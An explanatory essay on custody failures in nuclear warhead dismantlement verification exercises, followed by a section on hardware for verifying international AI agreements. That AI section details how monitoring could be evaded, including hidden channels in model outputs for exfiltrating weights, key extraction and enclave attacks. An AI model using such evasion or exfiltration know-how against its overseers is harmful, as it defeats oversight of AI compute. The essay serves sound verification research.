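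Sealing again took far too long. The inspectors sealed almost everything because they did not know the size of the object they were meant to protect, and so could not tell whether it would fit through an air hose. The evaluators recommended giving inspectors a general description of the object and basing the sealing plan on it. For a real warhead, the host might have to classify even that description, but it could perhaps declare a minimum size.

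### The unsealed container

The exercise went wrong on the Thursday afternoon, shortly after the imaginary dismantlement. The two published documents give roughly this sequence:

1. The procedures told the teams to seal the plutonium container first. They agreed to deal with the other containers before it, while an inspector watched the door.
2. A host proposed sealing the plutonium container in the equipment room, in the mistaken belief that the only suitable laptop was there and could not be moved. The one inspector present agreed without asking the team leader.
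3. The container went past the portal monitor on its trolley and into the equipment room. Nobody had searched that room for radioactive material or sealed its possible exits.
4. The inspector and several hosts talked in the corridor. A host entered the room, searched through a box and left.
5. While the inspector was busy with the electronic seal, the same host leaned over the open end of the operation, where the container still had no seal.
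6. A second inspector arrived, sent the surplus hosts away and had the first inspector replaced.
7. The only camera with a view of the container froze and then went blank.
8. The laptop failed to confirm the seal. A technician fetched another, which showed only that the seal was closed.
9. The teams recorded a new TRIS template of the container, and it left the building.

The inspectors reconstructed much of this from the video afterwards. On Friday they reported that they could not confidently rule out that someone had diverted plutonium. There might have been a hidden opening in the wall behind the container, or material attached to the trolley, which nobody had measured separately.

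The hosts admitted a share of the blame but were sure that no plutonium could have left. They wrote that one or two inspectors had always had the container in sight, but the inspectors concluded from the video that it had been left unattended for a time. The inspectors said the camera failure lasted more than 20 minutes, while the organisers said it lasted a few minutes and that a second camera still covered the room. The parties did not agree on how large the gap was, even though they had recordings, logs and cooperative witnesses.

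The incident was unplanned, and the evaluators traced it to poor preparation and unclear authority. Four of the six inspectors had little or no experience of verification, and two of the four hosts who answered the survey called themselves novices. Technicians wore the same shirts as hosts and sometimes did the hosts' work, so that as many as six people on the host's side surrounded one inspector. The plan that day already included the floating inspector, but only one inspector was present when the container moved.

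A real inspectorate would train its staff better, so the incident is weak evidence of how often trained teams would make this mistake. But a mistake by just one host and one inspector, both trying to be helpful, undid three days of work in a few minutes. A dishonest host could deliberately make the same suggestion late in the day to the most tired inspector.

### How the teams handled irregularities

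The procedures set out three stages for resolving disputes. Any inspector could object at any time, and the host would stop work if possible. The two team leaders would first try to settle the matter on the spot. If they failed, they would discuss it in a meeting room, where they could agree on extra checks. If that failed too, the inspectors would describe the problem in an appendix to their report, the host would add its comments, and a committee set up by the treaty would take over.

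This works when somebody notices the problem in time. The argument over the second inspector went through discussion to a compromise. When the container moved, the inspector on the spot did not object, so the first stage never began. The teams dealt with other irregularities in different ways:

| Irregularity | Response | Custody afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A host moved a camera while inspectors were checking it | The teams repositioned and resealed some cameras | Restored, after a long delay |
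| The inspectors' own storage device went into a computer that held inspection data | The host copied the files and returned the device | In doubt; the organisers called it a serious breach |
| Nobody had checked the laptops used for the electronic seal | A second laptop reported the seal closed | In doubt; the first could have altered the seal |
| The plutonium container stood unsealed in an unsearched room | The inspectors reviewed the video | Not restored |

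The problem with the laptops arose partly from the exercise itself, because the organisers forgot to declare the second one authenticated. But the evaluators' reasoning would apply to a real inspection. If the first laptop had put malicious code into the seal, a second laptop that only read the seal's status would not reveal it.

### Restoring custody after a gap

The teams could restore custody of a camera by repeating the check, because only the camera's current position and condition mattered. Inspectors can similarly restore custody of a room by searching it again. If the inspectors found a broken seal on a box of stored equipment, the procedures allowed them to withdraw the whole box and use a backup.

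A warhead's plutonium cannot be restored from a backup, and inspectors need to know its history. To restore custody after a gap, they need to compare measurements taken before and after it. In 2022 the inspectors had a template of the warhead before dismantlement and one of the plutonium container after the incident, but none of the container before the incident. The container template could show whether anybody disturbed the container later, but not whether anything was already missing when the template was made.

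In the story, however, Ipindovia had already dismantled several warheads under inspection. If any were of the same type, and the inspectors had kept templates of their plutonium containers, they could have compared the new container with those templates. A good match would have made a substantial loss unlikely, though small differences would have been hard to interpret. The documents contain no record of anyone proposing this.

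The inspectors also wanted to put the trolley through the portal monitor by itself and to repeat the TRIS measurement with the container on a different trolley, but by the time they thought of these checks the container had left the building. Another camera would have helped less than a simple rule that no container leaves until the inspectors have watched the recordings of its movements since the dismantlement and both team leaders have agreed to release it. For one afternoon's work, that means perhaps an hour or two of video, which a host could review quickly if the cameras recorded only closed containers.

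Someone has to decide what any remaining gap means. The hosts hoped that the treaty's commission would accept the dismantlement, but the exercise had no commission to rule on it. A real commission that rejected every imperfect inspection would deny honest hosts credit for weapons they had destroyed, but one that usually accepted such inspections would let a host stage an accident for each warhead whose plutonium it wanted to keep. A commission could reasonably tolerate a few unexplained gaps across 500 warheads if it counted them and required stricter checks when they became more frequent.

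The evaluators wanted future exercises to have a controller who would approve every departure from the procedures. This would make an exercise run more smoothly, but a real inspection has no neutral controller, so the inspectors' leader would need the power to stop work. In 2022 that leader sat outside the controlled area and sometimes heard from colleagues only through a host. A direct line between the leader and those colleagues would have been more useful than several of the new instruments.

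### Both programmes since 2022

The sponsors presented NuDiVe as a success. NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*, written after the NPT conference of August 2022, says the exercises showed that states with and without nuclear weapons can build a credible verification process together. It does not mention that the inspectors had withheld their confirmation four months earlier. The claim about cooperation is fair, since the teams worked together courteously to the end, but it does not show that the custody procedures worked.

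NuDiVe was one of several practical projects. IPNDV's *Phase II Summary Report* also lists a Belgian experiment on detecting fissile material and a Canadian demonstration of muon tomography, which uses natural particles from the upper atmosphere to detect dense material inside a closed container. In 2022, members wanted to move on to the disposal of nuclear material, inspections in hostile environments, and methods for large numbers of warheads. Large numbers would change the custody problem, because inspectors could spread their effort over a series of dismantlements instead of trying to achieve perfect custody in each one.

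By May 2024 the partnership had grown to 30 countries and the European Union, according to Switzerland and the United States' *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024). Neither it nor the Quad had a treaty to work for. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, warn that the skills needed for future negotiations may fade while arms control is stalled. They responded with a three-day workshop in which 25 diplomats, officials and military experts practised negotiating how to verify warheads. Given the experience of 2022, training inspectors looks at least as urgent.

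## How much confidence the procedures gave

British inspectors reported high confidence after following the imaginary Odin bomb through its dismantlement in June 2009. Norwegian inspectors who visited a British site in December 2010 had little confidence in what they had found. The difference could reflect the procedures, the host's attitude or the task. From 2013, the UK–Norway teams ran exercises with King's College London to study how reliable such statements of confidence are.

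### High confidence in 2009, low in 2010

In its report on the 2010 exercise, the UK-Norway Initiative attributes much of the difference to attitude. The planners had told both teams in 2008 and 2009 to collaborate. For 2010 they told the host to put security first, expected a more confrontational exercise, and accepted that the inspectors might leave dissatisfied. But they also changed other things:

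| | December 2008 | June 2009 | December 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Get to know the site and plan the next visit | Follow a bomb through dismantlement | Get to know one storage building, try seals, plan a later inspection |
| Inspectors | British | British | Norwegian |
| Host's attitude | Cooperative | Cooperative | Security first, help only on request |
| Safety and security rules | Light | Light | Modelled on a nuclear weapons site |
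| Inspectors' confidence | Higher than in 2010 | High | Low |

The 2009 inspectors had several days, a definite object to follow and an earlier visit to build on, whereas the 2010 inspectors had only one day on site. The 2008 visit is a fairer comparison with 2010 because the tasks were similar. Its inspectors were also more confident than those in 2010, so the task probably does not explain the whole difference. But the inspectors, the site and the rules changed along with the host's attitude, so nobody can separate their effects.

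The 2010 inspectors also had good reasons, unrelated to the mood, not to be highly confident. Without building plans, they could not identify the routes by which material might leave, and they were unsure how the building fitted into the dismantlement process.

The 2009 verdict is more questionable, given the covered tools and the unchecked equipment. A friendly host may have raised the inspectors' confidence by giving them more information, which would justify it, or by making them less suspicious, which would not, since a cheating host also has reason to be friendly. In their 2015 paper, Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledged that a cooperative host has advantages but concluded that only agreed, unambiguous procedures can protect an inspection against a change in either side's behaviour.

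### Trust and confidence

The same paper distinguishes *trust*, a belief about the other side's intentions, from *confidence*, a judgement based on evidence. A state may trust another completely and still be unable to detect cheating. Norway and the United Kingdom warned that inspectors who know their hosts well may mistake their trust in those hosts for confidence in the process.

A simple calculation shows how easily that can happen. Suppose the inspectors begin by thinking there is a chance *p* that the host is cheating, and their procedures would catch cheating with probability *d*. If the procedures never raise a false alarm and the inspectors find nothing wrong, the remaining chance that the host is cheating is:

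*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

An inspector who trusts the host can be more confident after a useless inspection than a wary inspector is after a good one. The trusting inspector might put *p*, the chance that the host is cheating, at 1 per cent. If the procedures cannot detect cheating, *d* is zero and the estimate stays at 1 per cent. A wary inspector might start at 30 per cent, use procedures that catch nine cheats out of ten, find nothing, and finish at about 4 per cent.

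Rivals need a high *d* because they cannot rely on a low *p*. The inspectors' statements in 2009 and 2010 combined the two, and neither exercise measured *d*.

### The student exercises

The earlier exercises had left the UK–Norway teams asking what "high confidence" means when access is restricted, how inspectors gain or lose it, how to measure it, and how much is enough.

They designed the student exercises with King's College London to investigate these questions and to train future inspectors. The exercises took place in Kjeller, Norway, in facilities associated with a research reactor. The teams had held six by April 2015, with students from universities in Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Reistad (2016), in *Disarmament Verification*, gives a total of eight.

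The organisers gave lectures before each exercise, then briefed the students on their mission, the treaty and the rules of managed access. They wanted the students to be uncertain about the inspection, not about how the exercise worked.

Brunts (2020) describes the scenario in *Brunts on Bowen and ElBahtimy and Hobbs and Moran*, a review of the book that came out of the project. Inspectors visit a dismantlement plant where the chain of custody has already broken. They discuss the cause with the host and negotiate whether to accept the gap, although nobody can now observe what happened. The problem was well chosen, since inspectors at the 2022 NuDiVe exercise faced much the same decision about their unsealed container.

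The researchers controlled the technical information, which affects confidence, and the human factors, which affect trust, and looked for effects on the inspectors' overall assessment. They used questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and observation, and also collected the students' views during play. Those views are especially useful because people who already know their team's verdict may adjust their account of how they reached it.

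Bowen and Elbahtimy published the findings with Hobbs and Moran in *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2018). They argue that inspectors can never observe everything, and that inspectors' perceptions of the host's intentions can influence how they judge what they haven't seen. According to Brunts, the researchers found that trust played a "subtle but powerful role" and thought it dangerous to treat verification as purely technical.

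This is reasonable evidence that inspectors' impressions of the host affect their conclusions, but it does not establish how large the effect is. *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) describes the data as qualitative, and there were few exercises. Suppose eight teams each gave one verdict, and three of the four with a friendly host accepted the explanation, compared with one of the four with an unfriendly host. If the host's attitude made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur about 24 per cent of the time.

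The students also had much less at stake than real inspectors. Bowen and colleagues called for more research on hostile relationships and on hosts that might deceive. Brunts expects trust to matter even more in those cases. Suspicious inspectors might also reject an honest explanation as readily as friendly ones accept a false one.

### Measuring the procedures

British researchers had considered measuring how well whole verification systems perform long before the student exercises. Plant reports that an AWE study in 2000 proposed this as one of five research themes. It is missing from Plant's list of the subjects that remained a few years later.

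*Using simulation to evaluate warhead monitoring system effectiveness* (Perkins, Brigantic and colleagues, 2015), a later proposal from the United States, recommends a computer model that follows warheads through a series of events and decisions. The model has separate modules for warhead confirmation, chain of custody and dismantlement. Planners can change the order, frequency or combination of checks and compare the results, which would be far too expensive with real teams in a real plant. They can also use the model to look for weaknesses in a plan, though only at a basic level.

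Such a model needs realistic failure rates. If nobody knows how often a tired inspector overlooks a replaced seal, the planners have to guess, and the model's result will be no more reliable than their guess.

Exercises could supply these rates if the host's team secretly tried to cheat. If the inspectors caught all of 29 attempts, their true miss rate would probably be below one in ten, because inspectors who missed one attempt in ten on average would catch all 29 less than 5 per cent of the time. An exercise could hardly include 29 diversions of a whole warhead, but it could include 29 smaller tricks, such as a swapped seal or a radioactive source in a toolbox. The inspectors should not know how many attempts to expect, and some days should have none, so that the organisers can also count false alarms.

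Even a reliable detection rate would leave open how much confidence is enough. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that this depends on the treaty. One missing warhead matters more if the host claims to be giving up its last ten than if it is keeping 500. Delegates at their 2011 workshop thought inspectors were more likely to reach sufficient confidence if a treaty covered more of a weapon's life than just its dismantlement.

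### Two hundred seals

False alarms can reduce the value of a check even when the seals work almost perfectly. Suppose a store has 200 seals, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of appearing disturbed at an inspection when nobody has touched it. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent

The inspectors should expect an average of two false alarms per visit, or about 100 over 50 visits. If the host opens one container during that time and its seal shows the damage, that will add one true alarm. An inspector who blames every alarm on a scratched seal or a badly aimed camera will be right about 99 per cent of the time but will miss the opened container.

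Other pressures encourage the same habit. Each investigation keeps inspectors in a building the host wants back, and the host can point out that the last dozen alarms had innocent causes. The inspectors may also want the treaty to succeed. Delegates at the 2011 workshop noted that both sides have this incentive, because a failure would reflect badly on the process and could damage the host's reputation.

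A false accusation can do serious harm too. Mayhew and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations and their joint commission could not settle the dispute. They recommend raising concerns early, and privately where possible, because positions tend to become fixed once accusations are public.

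The inspectors could respond by ignoring up to five alarms per visit. They would then wrongly accuse an honest host at fewer than 2 per cent of visits, but a host that opened one container would also stay within the limit about 95 per cent of the time. Counting alarms can therefore reveal tampering with many seals at once, but would usually miss the removal of a single warhead.

Better seals would help, but reducing the chance of at least one false alarm per visit to 5 per cent would require a much lower false-alarm rate for each seal, about 1 in 3,900.

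A second check is more practical. If it also has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and its errors are independent of the first check's, the chance that at least one untouched seal fails both is about 2 per cent per visit. The inspectors could examine another seal on the same container or repeat a radiation measurement. A second photograph of the same seal would not be an independent check, because a scratched seal will probably look scratched again.

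Inspectors should do this check for every alarm, before discussing possible explanations with the host. A fixed rule makes the check routine, so asking for it is not an accusation. It also leaves inspectors no discretion to skip the check because they like the host or want to finish early.

### A laboratory for disarmament or for diplomacy

In 2007 Margaret Beckett, then Britain's foreign secretary, said the country should become a "disarmament laboratory". Plant asks whether it has instead become "a laboratory for the diplomacy of disarmament". On this view, the research mainly shows other states that Britain takes disarmament seriously while it keeps its own weapons.

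As part of the case, Plant puts the research budget at less than 0.01 per cent of spending on nuclear weapons, but this seems to compare one year of research with ten years of weapons spending. On the paper's own figures, £2–3 million a year against roughly £4 billion, the share is between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent, which is still very small. The United States spent about $5 million a year on university research alone, while British academics could take part only as subcontractors to AWE. The British programme also appears to have left out the military unit responsible for existing arms control commitments.

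Plant suggests that domestic politics was a motive for Britain's verification research. When Parliament voted in March 2007 to keep the country's nuclear weapons, more than a quarter of Labour MPs opposed their own government. The research gave the party's leaders something to offer these sceptics. Plant calls this explanation cynical and does not consider it the whole truth. But Britain has also reduced its arsenal without letting anyone verify the cuts, even though verifying them would have been an obvious use for the research.

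Norway and the United Kingdom instead justify their work by saying that it was the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and one without, and that it showed foreign inspectors could enter sensitive buildings without learning secrets. The workshop delegates thought exercises were a good way to find problems before a treaty depended on solving them. IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* likewise emphasises shared knowledge and the chance to challenge assumptions.

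Plant accepts part of this argument. Cooperation between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states now seems unremarkable, which Plant regards as a success of the UK–Norway work. Plant calls the overall result a "mixed scorecard" because Britain knows more than it did in 1998 but has not built a practical capability. The work has continued. According to the Norwegian Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority, about 40 people from the four Quad countries took part in an exercise at Sandia on continuous monitoring, which could help reveal whether a state is secretly making or maintaining weapons.

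The record suggests that the programme did not exist only for show. Britain did its most substantial work with the United States and kept quiet about it for years, although Plant attributes the silence partly to American politics. The UK–Norway planners also designed the 2010 exercise knowing that it might go badly, and then reported publicly that the inspectors' confidence was low.

Plant's criticism is stronger when applied to what the programmes have not tested. Diplomats have more use for an exercise that ends with two teams working well together than for one in which the host secretly removes material and the inspectors miss it, but a future treaty's negotiators would learn much more about the procedures from the second. Staging such attempts and publishing how many the inspectors missed would be a good answer to Plant, and would probably cost little more than the exercises these states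 already hold.

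## What an AI agreement would place under joint custody

Since 2024, researchers have described what equipment for monitoring AI chips would measure, who would make it and who would guard it. A few parts are already sold for other purposes, but most are still designs or early prototypes.

### What an agreement might limit

AI chips are processors designed for the large parallel calculations that AI needs. Developers use thousands of them together to *train* a model and then to run it for customers (*inference*). Training produces the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its answers.

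The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, published a full draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agreement would create a coalition, led by the United States and China, to limit training runs by their total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The coalition would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to approve and monitor any between 10²² and 10²⁴. A chip that sustained 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 63 years to reach the upper threshold, but 1,000 such chips would take about 23 days. The upper threshold is low by current standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations. The coalition would also locate existing AI chips,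 gather them in monitored facilities and track new ones.

Other rules might cover what people do with a model. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, suggests allowing only approved models and banning uses such as covert influence campaigns. A count of operations is poor evidence of compliance with such rules, so Cankaya wants records that identify each pass of data through a model.

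The host has good reasons not to show these records to anyone. A rival that obtained the weights could run the model without paying to train it, and the code and training data would help it build the next one. Usage records also contain customers' private data and perhaps military secrets. Inspectors would therefore need an equivalent of the information barrier.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' task into four questions: whether the host described its declared work accurately, whether that work followed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether the host has hidden data centres.

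Monitoring devices in a declared data centre can help with only the first three. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first as forbidden work comes to need fewer chips. They cite Epoch AI, a research group that searched public sources for large data centres and located 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

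### Six kinds of object

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each meant to be sufficient by itself. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The other three use security features in the chips, taps on network cables, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The taps and sensors would probably both need the same trusted computers to analyse their data, so these last three layers are less independent than they look.

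Taken together, the proposals would have both sides rely on six kinds of object:

| Object | What goes in | What comes out | Who builds it | Who holds it | What a tampered unit could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip with security features | Code, data and weights | Results, with signed certificates describing the work | Commercial chip companies | Host | Sign false certificates or omit work |
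| Monitoring device beside the chip | Power readings, or all data entering and leaving the chip | Measurements or a compliance report | A maker both sides accept | Host, under inspection | Hide work, leak secrets or disable chips |
| Network tap | Data passing through a cable | Samples or hashes | Both sides, jointly or part by part | Host's building, with both sides watching | Miss traffic, or send secrets to the inspector |
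| Sealed enclosure | Chips and monitoring devices | Signs of entry, or a signal that disables the chip | A maker both sides accept | Host | Conceal entry or disable sound chips |
| Stored records | Inputs, outputs and intermediate weights | Samples on request | Host | Host keeps the contents, inspector keeps the hashes | Present permitted work in place of forbidden work |
| Cluster for re-running work | Sampled records | An agreed result, such as pass or fail | Inspector | Inspector runs it, host controls what leaves | Approve false records or copy weights |

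### Security features inside the chip

*Secure boot* prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software. *Confidential Computing* runs a program in a protected part of the chip, where even the machine's owner should not be able to read the data, and signs a statement of which program ran. With both features, a chip could certify that a particular model came from particular code and data.

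A host could try to withhold a damaging certificate, so Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a secure count of the certificates it has issued. If the count is 5,000 and the host hands over 4,990, the inspectors know that ten are missing. Tampering with secure boot must at least leave evidence, and unless the chips are fully tamper-proof, inspectors would have to check a random sample of them for that evidence.

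These certificates depend on a secret key stored in the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), MIRI's catalogue of methods, describes a location check with the same weakness. The chip answers signals from several servers, and a reply within 10 milliseconds means it is at most 1,500 kilometres from that server, because no signal travels faster than light. But a host that has extracted the key can have another machine answer from the declared site while the chip works elsewhere.

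The inspector may not trust the company that designed the chip or the factory that made it. Baker and colleagues propose taking apart a random sample of chips layer by layer and comparing them with the design under a microscope. This could show that a chip matches its design, but someone would still have to check the design for a back door. A hardware flaw usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This is a strong argument for putting the monitoring in a separate device.

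### Devices beside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an ambitious version called FlexHEG. A *guarantee processor* shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and can read everything that passes between the chip and the outside world. It could sign reports on the chip's work or block work that breaks the rules. Ideally, anyone could examine its design.

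An inspector with secret access to such a device could shut down the host's chips as well as read their data. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of a device to enforce the rules.

Sensors are simpler. They record power, temperature or electromagnetic signals, and inspectors check whether the declared work explains the readings. If a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, it uses 7.2 million chip-hours. A method accurate to 5 per cent could miss 360,000 of them, equal to 500 chips running for the full 30 days. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips could do about 6.5 × 10²³ operations, enough for a training run that would need approval under the MIRI draft.

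For both taps and sensors, Baker and colleagues recommend one simple, open design for all parties, perhaps developed jointly. The host could oversee manufacture, scan the devices, take a random sample apart and limit what they transmit. The inspector would rely on suppliers it trusts and on tamper-evident enclosures, and would regularly inspect a random sample of the enclosures. High precision might require one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One per rack would be much cheaper but would leave larger errors.

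### Taps on the cables

A *network tap* copies data as it passes through a cable. Taps between individual chips would give the most detailed record, but Baker and colleagues calculate that one such tap could fill a one-terabyte disk in 0.1 to 10 seconds. Designers therefore have to keep only samples or reduce the data to hashes, the short codes that the NuDiVe inspectors used for their photographs and video.

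Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, chose hashes. Their Secure Gateway Device would sit between the data centre's chips and the outside world. For outgoing data, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The device overwrites parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, such as padding and arbitrary identification numbers.
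2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no message either.
3. A processor that the inspector relies on calculates hashes of the contents.
4. A processor that the host relies on controls the timing of the hashes.
5. The hashes travel to the inspector through an optical fibre. A passive splitter gives the host a copy of the same light, so the host can check that only correct hashes leave.
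6. The host stores the original data.

The new identification numbers have to be unpredictable, but if one side chose them alone, it could use them to send a message. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. For example, 0110 and 1010 give 1100, with a 1 wherever the digits differ. Nobody can predict the result as long as at least one side chose at random.

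In this design, both sides need to trust only the optical parts, which they can inspect, rather than a processor that only one of them understands. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* shows why this matters. Researchers have hidden malicious functions in a chip by altering the treatment of its silicon, without adding circuitry, and such changes are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

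The gateway makes it harder to secretly get the results of forbidden work out of the data centre, but it cannot stop the work itself. A large gap remains because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question, and a host could use these variations as a code. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 200,000 chips could hide about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the host controls every answer and all the chips are fully busy. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would remove most of the gap.

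The design also assumes there is no other route out of the building, such as a radio transmitter or a signal in the power lines. Taps inside the cluster would provide a second check, but Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* leaves open whether the fibres there carry enough light to split without amplification.

### Sealed chips and racks

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two main types of enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure, like those in the warhead exercises, is useful if inspectors can visit and nobody needs to stop misuse immediately. A tamper-responsive one disables the chip when it detects tampering. Another design combines the two by deriving a secret key from physical irregularities in the enclosure, so that opening it corrupts the key. In FlexHEG, the response to tampering would erase the secret keys and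 could also blow microscopic fuses to make the chip permanently useless.

Automatic destruction makes false alarms expensive. If each of 100,000 chips had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, the host would lose about 100 chips a year, worth 3 million dollars at the price Baker and colleagues use. The host can bear that cost, but it will want to know that an inspector cannot trigger the mechanism.

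An enclosure could hold one chip, a whole rack or something larger. Larger enclosures mean fewer objects to inspect, but technicians have to open them more often. Cankaya and colleagues estimate about 96 hardware failures a day in a data centre with 200,000 chips. If a quarter of these needed a repair inside an enclosure, technicians would open enclosures 24 times a day, and each time someone would have to watch the work and reseal the enclosure.

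### Records and the cluster that checks them

The host would keep the records because they contain its secrets, while the inspector would keep the hashes to detect any later change to the records. The check works only if the tap calculated the hashes correctly. A random hardware error can also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch would not prove cheating. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on stages of disclosure and investigation that end with a finding of either error or malice.

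If the 200,000 chips above each produced 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second, with about 200 bytes of packaging per token, a host would store roughly 7 petabytes a day before compression. Cankaya and colleagues still consider the cost negligible compared with that of the data centre.

To check the records, the inspector picks some at random, and the host loads them into a separate cluster that repeats the calculations. If a share *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

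1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 gives a 96 per cent chance of finding a false one, however many records there are. This assumes that the cluster detects every false record it receives.

That requirement is difficult to meet for training. The host would declare the weights at intermediate points, along with the code and data used between them, and the cluster would rerun randomly chosen stretches. Rounding can make two honest runs differ slightly, so the cluster has to allow some difference, which a host might exploit to construct a false history that passes. Baker and colleagues suggest further tests to rule out such histories, but it is still unclear which tests would be enough.

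The inspector and the host would also divide control of the cluster. Baker and colleagues would have the inspector supply, secure and operate the computers. The host would control the surrounding room, block radio signals and check people as they leave, so that only the agreed result gets out. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls for a similar "mutually verified data center" and considers placing it on neutral ground. This facility would work with narrow-purpose verification hardware installed in ordinary data centres.

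The inspector might need the same type of chip as the host to reproduce the host's results exactly, and that chip could have a back door. Imitating the chip in software would avoid the risk, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this would cost around 10,000 times as much. Cankaya instead proposes repeating the calculation on several machines of different origin and comparing the answers. This works well unless the machines share a flaw, but it leaves more computers to guard.

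### What to watch and what to sample

Baker and colleagues hope that joint design and inspection could make a device acceptable to both sides. Cankaya starts from the opposite assumption, that neither state will trust a processor it did not make itself, and assigns custody accordingly:

| Treatment | Objects |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | People entering and leaving, the devices they touch, cables to the taps, radio and acoustic signals, the outer perimeter |
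| Random inspection | Optical parts, the sensors that monitor for hidden signals, the origin of each device, any seals |
| No trust, even after inspection | Processors made outside the country relying on them, and foreign software that nobody can formally prove correct |

Cankaya treats seals only as a supplement to other protections against a state. Cameras, sensors and perhaps guards from different backgrounds would watch the equipment throughout its use. This approach avoids the hardest question about processors but requires much more physical surveillance, and a host may object to foreign guards as strongly as to foreign chips.

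On-site inspectors are also the most common element in the wider literature. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found inspectors in seven, tamper-proof cameras in five, monitoring devices separate from the chips in four, and re-runs of declared work in three. MIRI's *Summary*, a March 2026 guide to its catalogue, suggests inspections under an arrangement like the START treaty. Inspectors would count chips, examine them for tampering, check security and install cameras.

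### Estimates of readiness

The main proposals give different estimates of what states could use now:

| Source | Ready now | Still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes and interviews, with little preparation | Chip features, taps and sensors, which a host could probably circumvent without substantial further research |
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections | Most other methods, which need years of development; one version of FlexHEG might take under two years to design and test |
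| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool AI resources | Rules on data-centre computation, which states could verify after five years of serious effort |
| Scher and colleagues | The whole draft agreement, in technical terms | Political support; future advances in AI could also weaken the agreement |

Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today, whereas Scher and colleagues think their MIRI draft would work if states adopted it now. These views are compatible because the draft has a crude fallback. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that inspectors would initially have continuing physical access to the chips, and the host would switch off any hardware whose use the inspectors could not verify. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is off without learning any secrets, but the host loses the use of it, so new devices are needed mainly to let permitted work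 continue.

Inspection has limits too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose highest level combines short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring. The researchers who devised the scale consider that level not yet feasible.

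These estimates are expert judgements, and progress on the devices has been slow. The hardware firm Amodo Design graded 17 engineering tasks needed for taps and re-running, and found four active, six not started and seven not on track. It was uncertain about memory wipes, which are meant to show that a chip's memory holds nothing hidden. These findings come from a summary of the firm's progress report included with *Fides*, an open-source program that imitates a packet-hashing tap.

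### What developers have built

Security features inside chips are the most advanced part. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends Confidential Computing across a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. *GuardAIn* describes a prototype that adds similar protection to Huawei's Ascend 910A chip by modifying its firmware, so some existing chips may not need new hardware. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted Confidential Computing with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test models confidentially.

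None of these protections was designed for a chip whose owner is a state trying to cheat. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, reports that a cheap attack requiring physical access defeated the latest versions from all three chipmakers. A host always has physical access, so the protections need a trustworthy enclosure or constant surveillance around them.

The evidence for enclosures is thinner:

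- jonathan h, writing on the forum LessWrong for the company TamperSec, says its enclosures prevent even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. The post is a recruitment notice for engineers to design and prototype hardware, and gives no test results.
- PL Network, a directory of technology projects, lists a team that reports having shown prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at a security forum, also without measurements.
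- A talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, presented a demonstration of a tamper response that physically destroys the processor. It addressed whether destruction is possible, which is easier than detecting every intrusion without false alarms.
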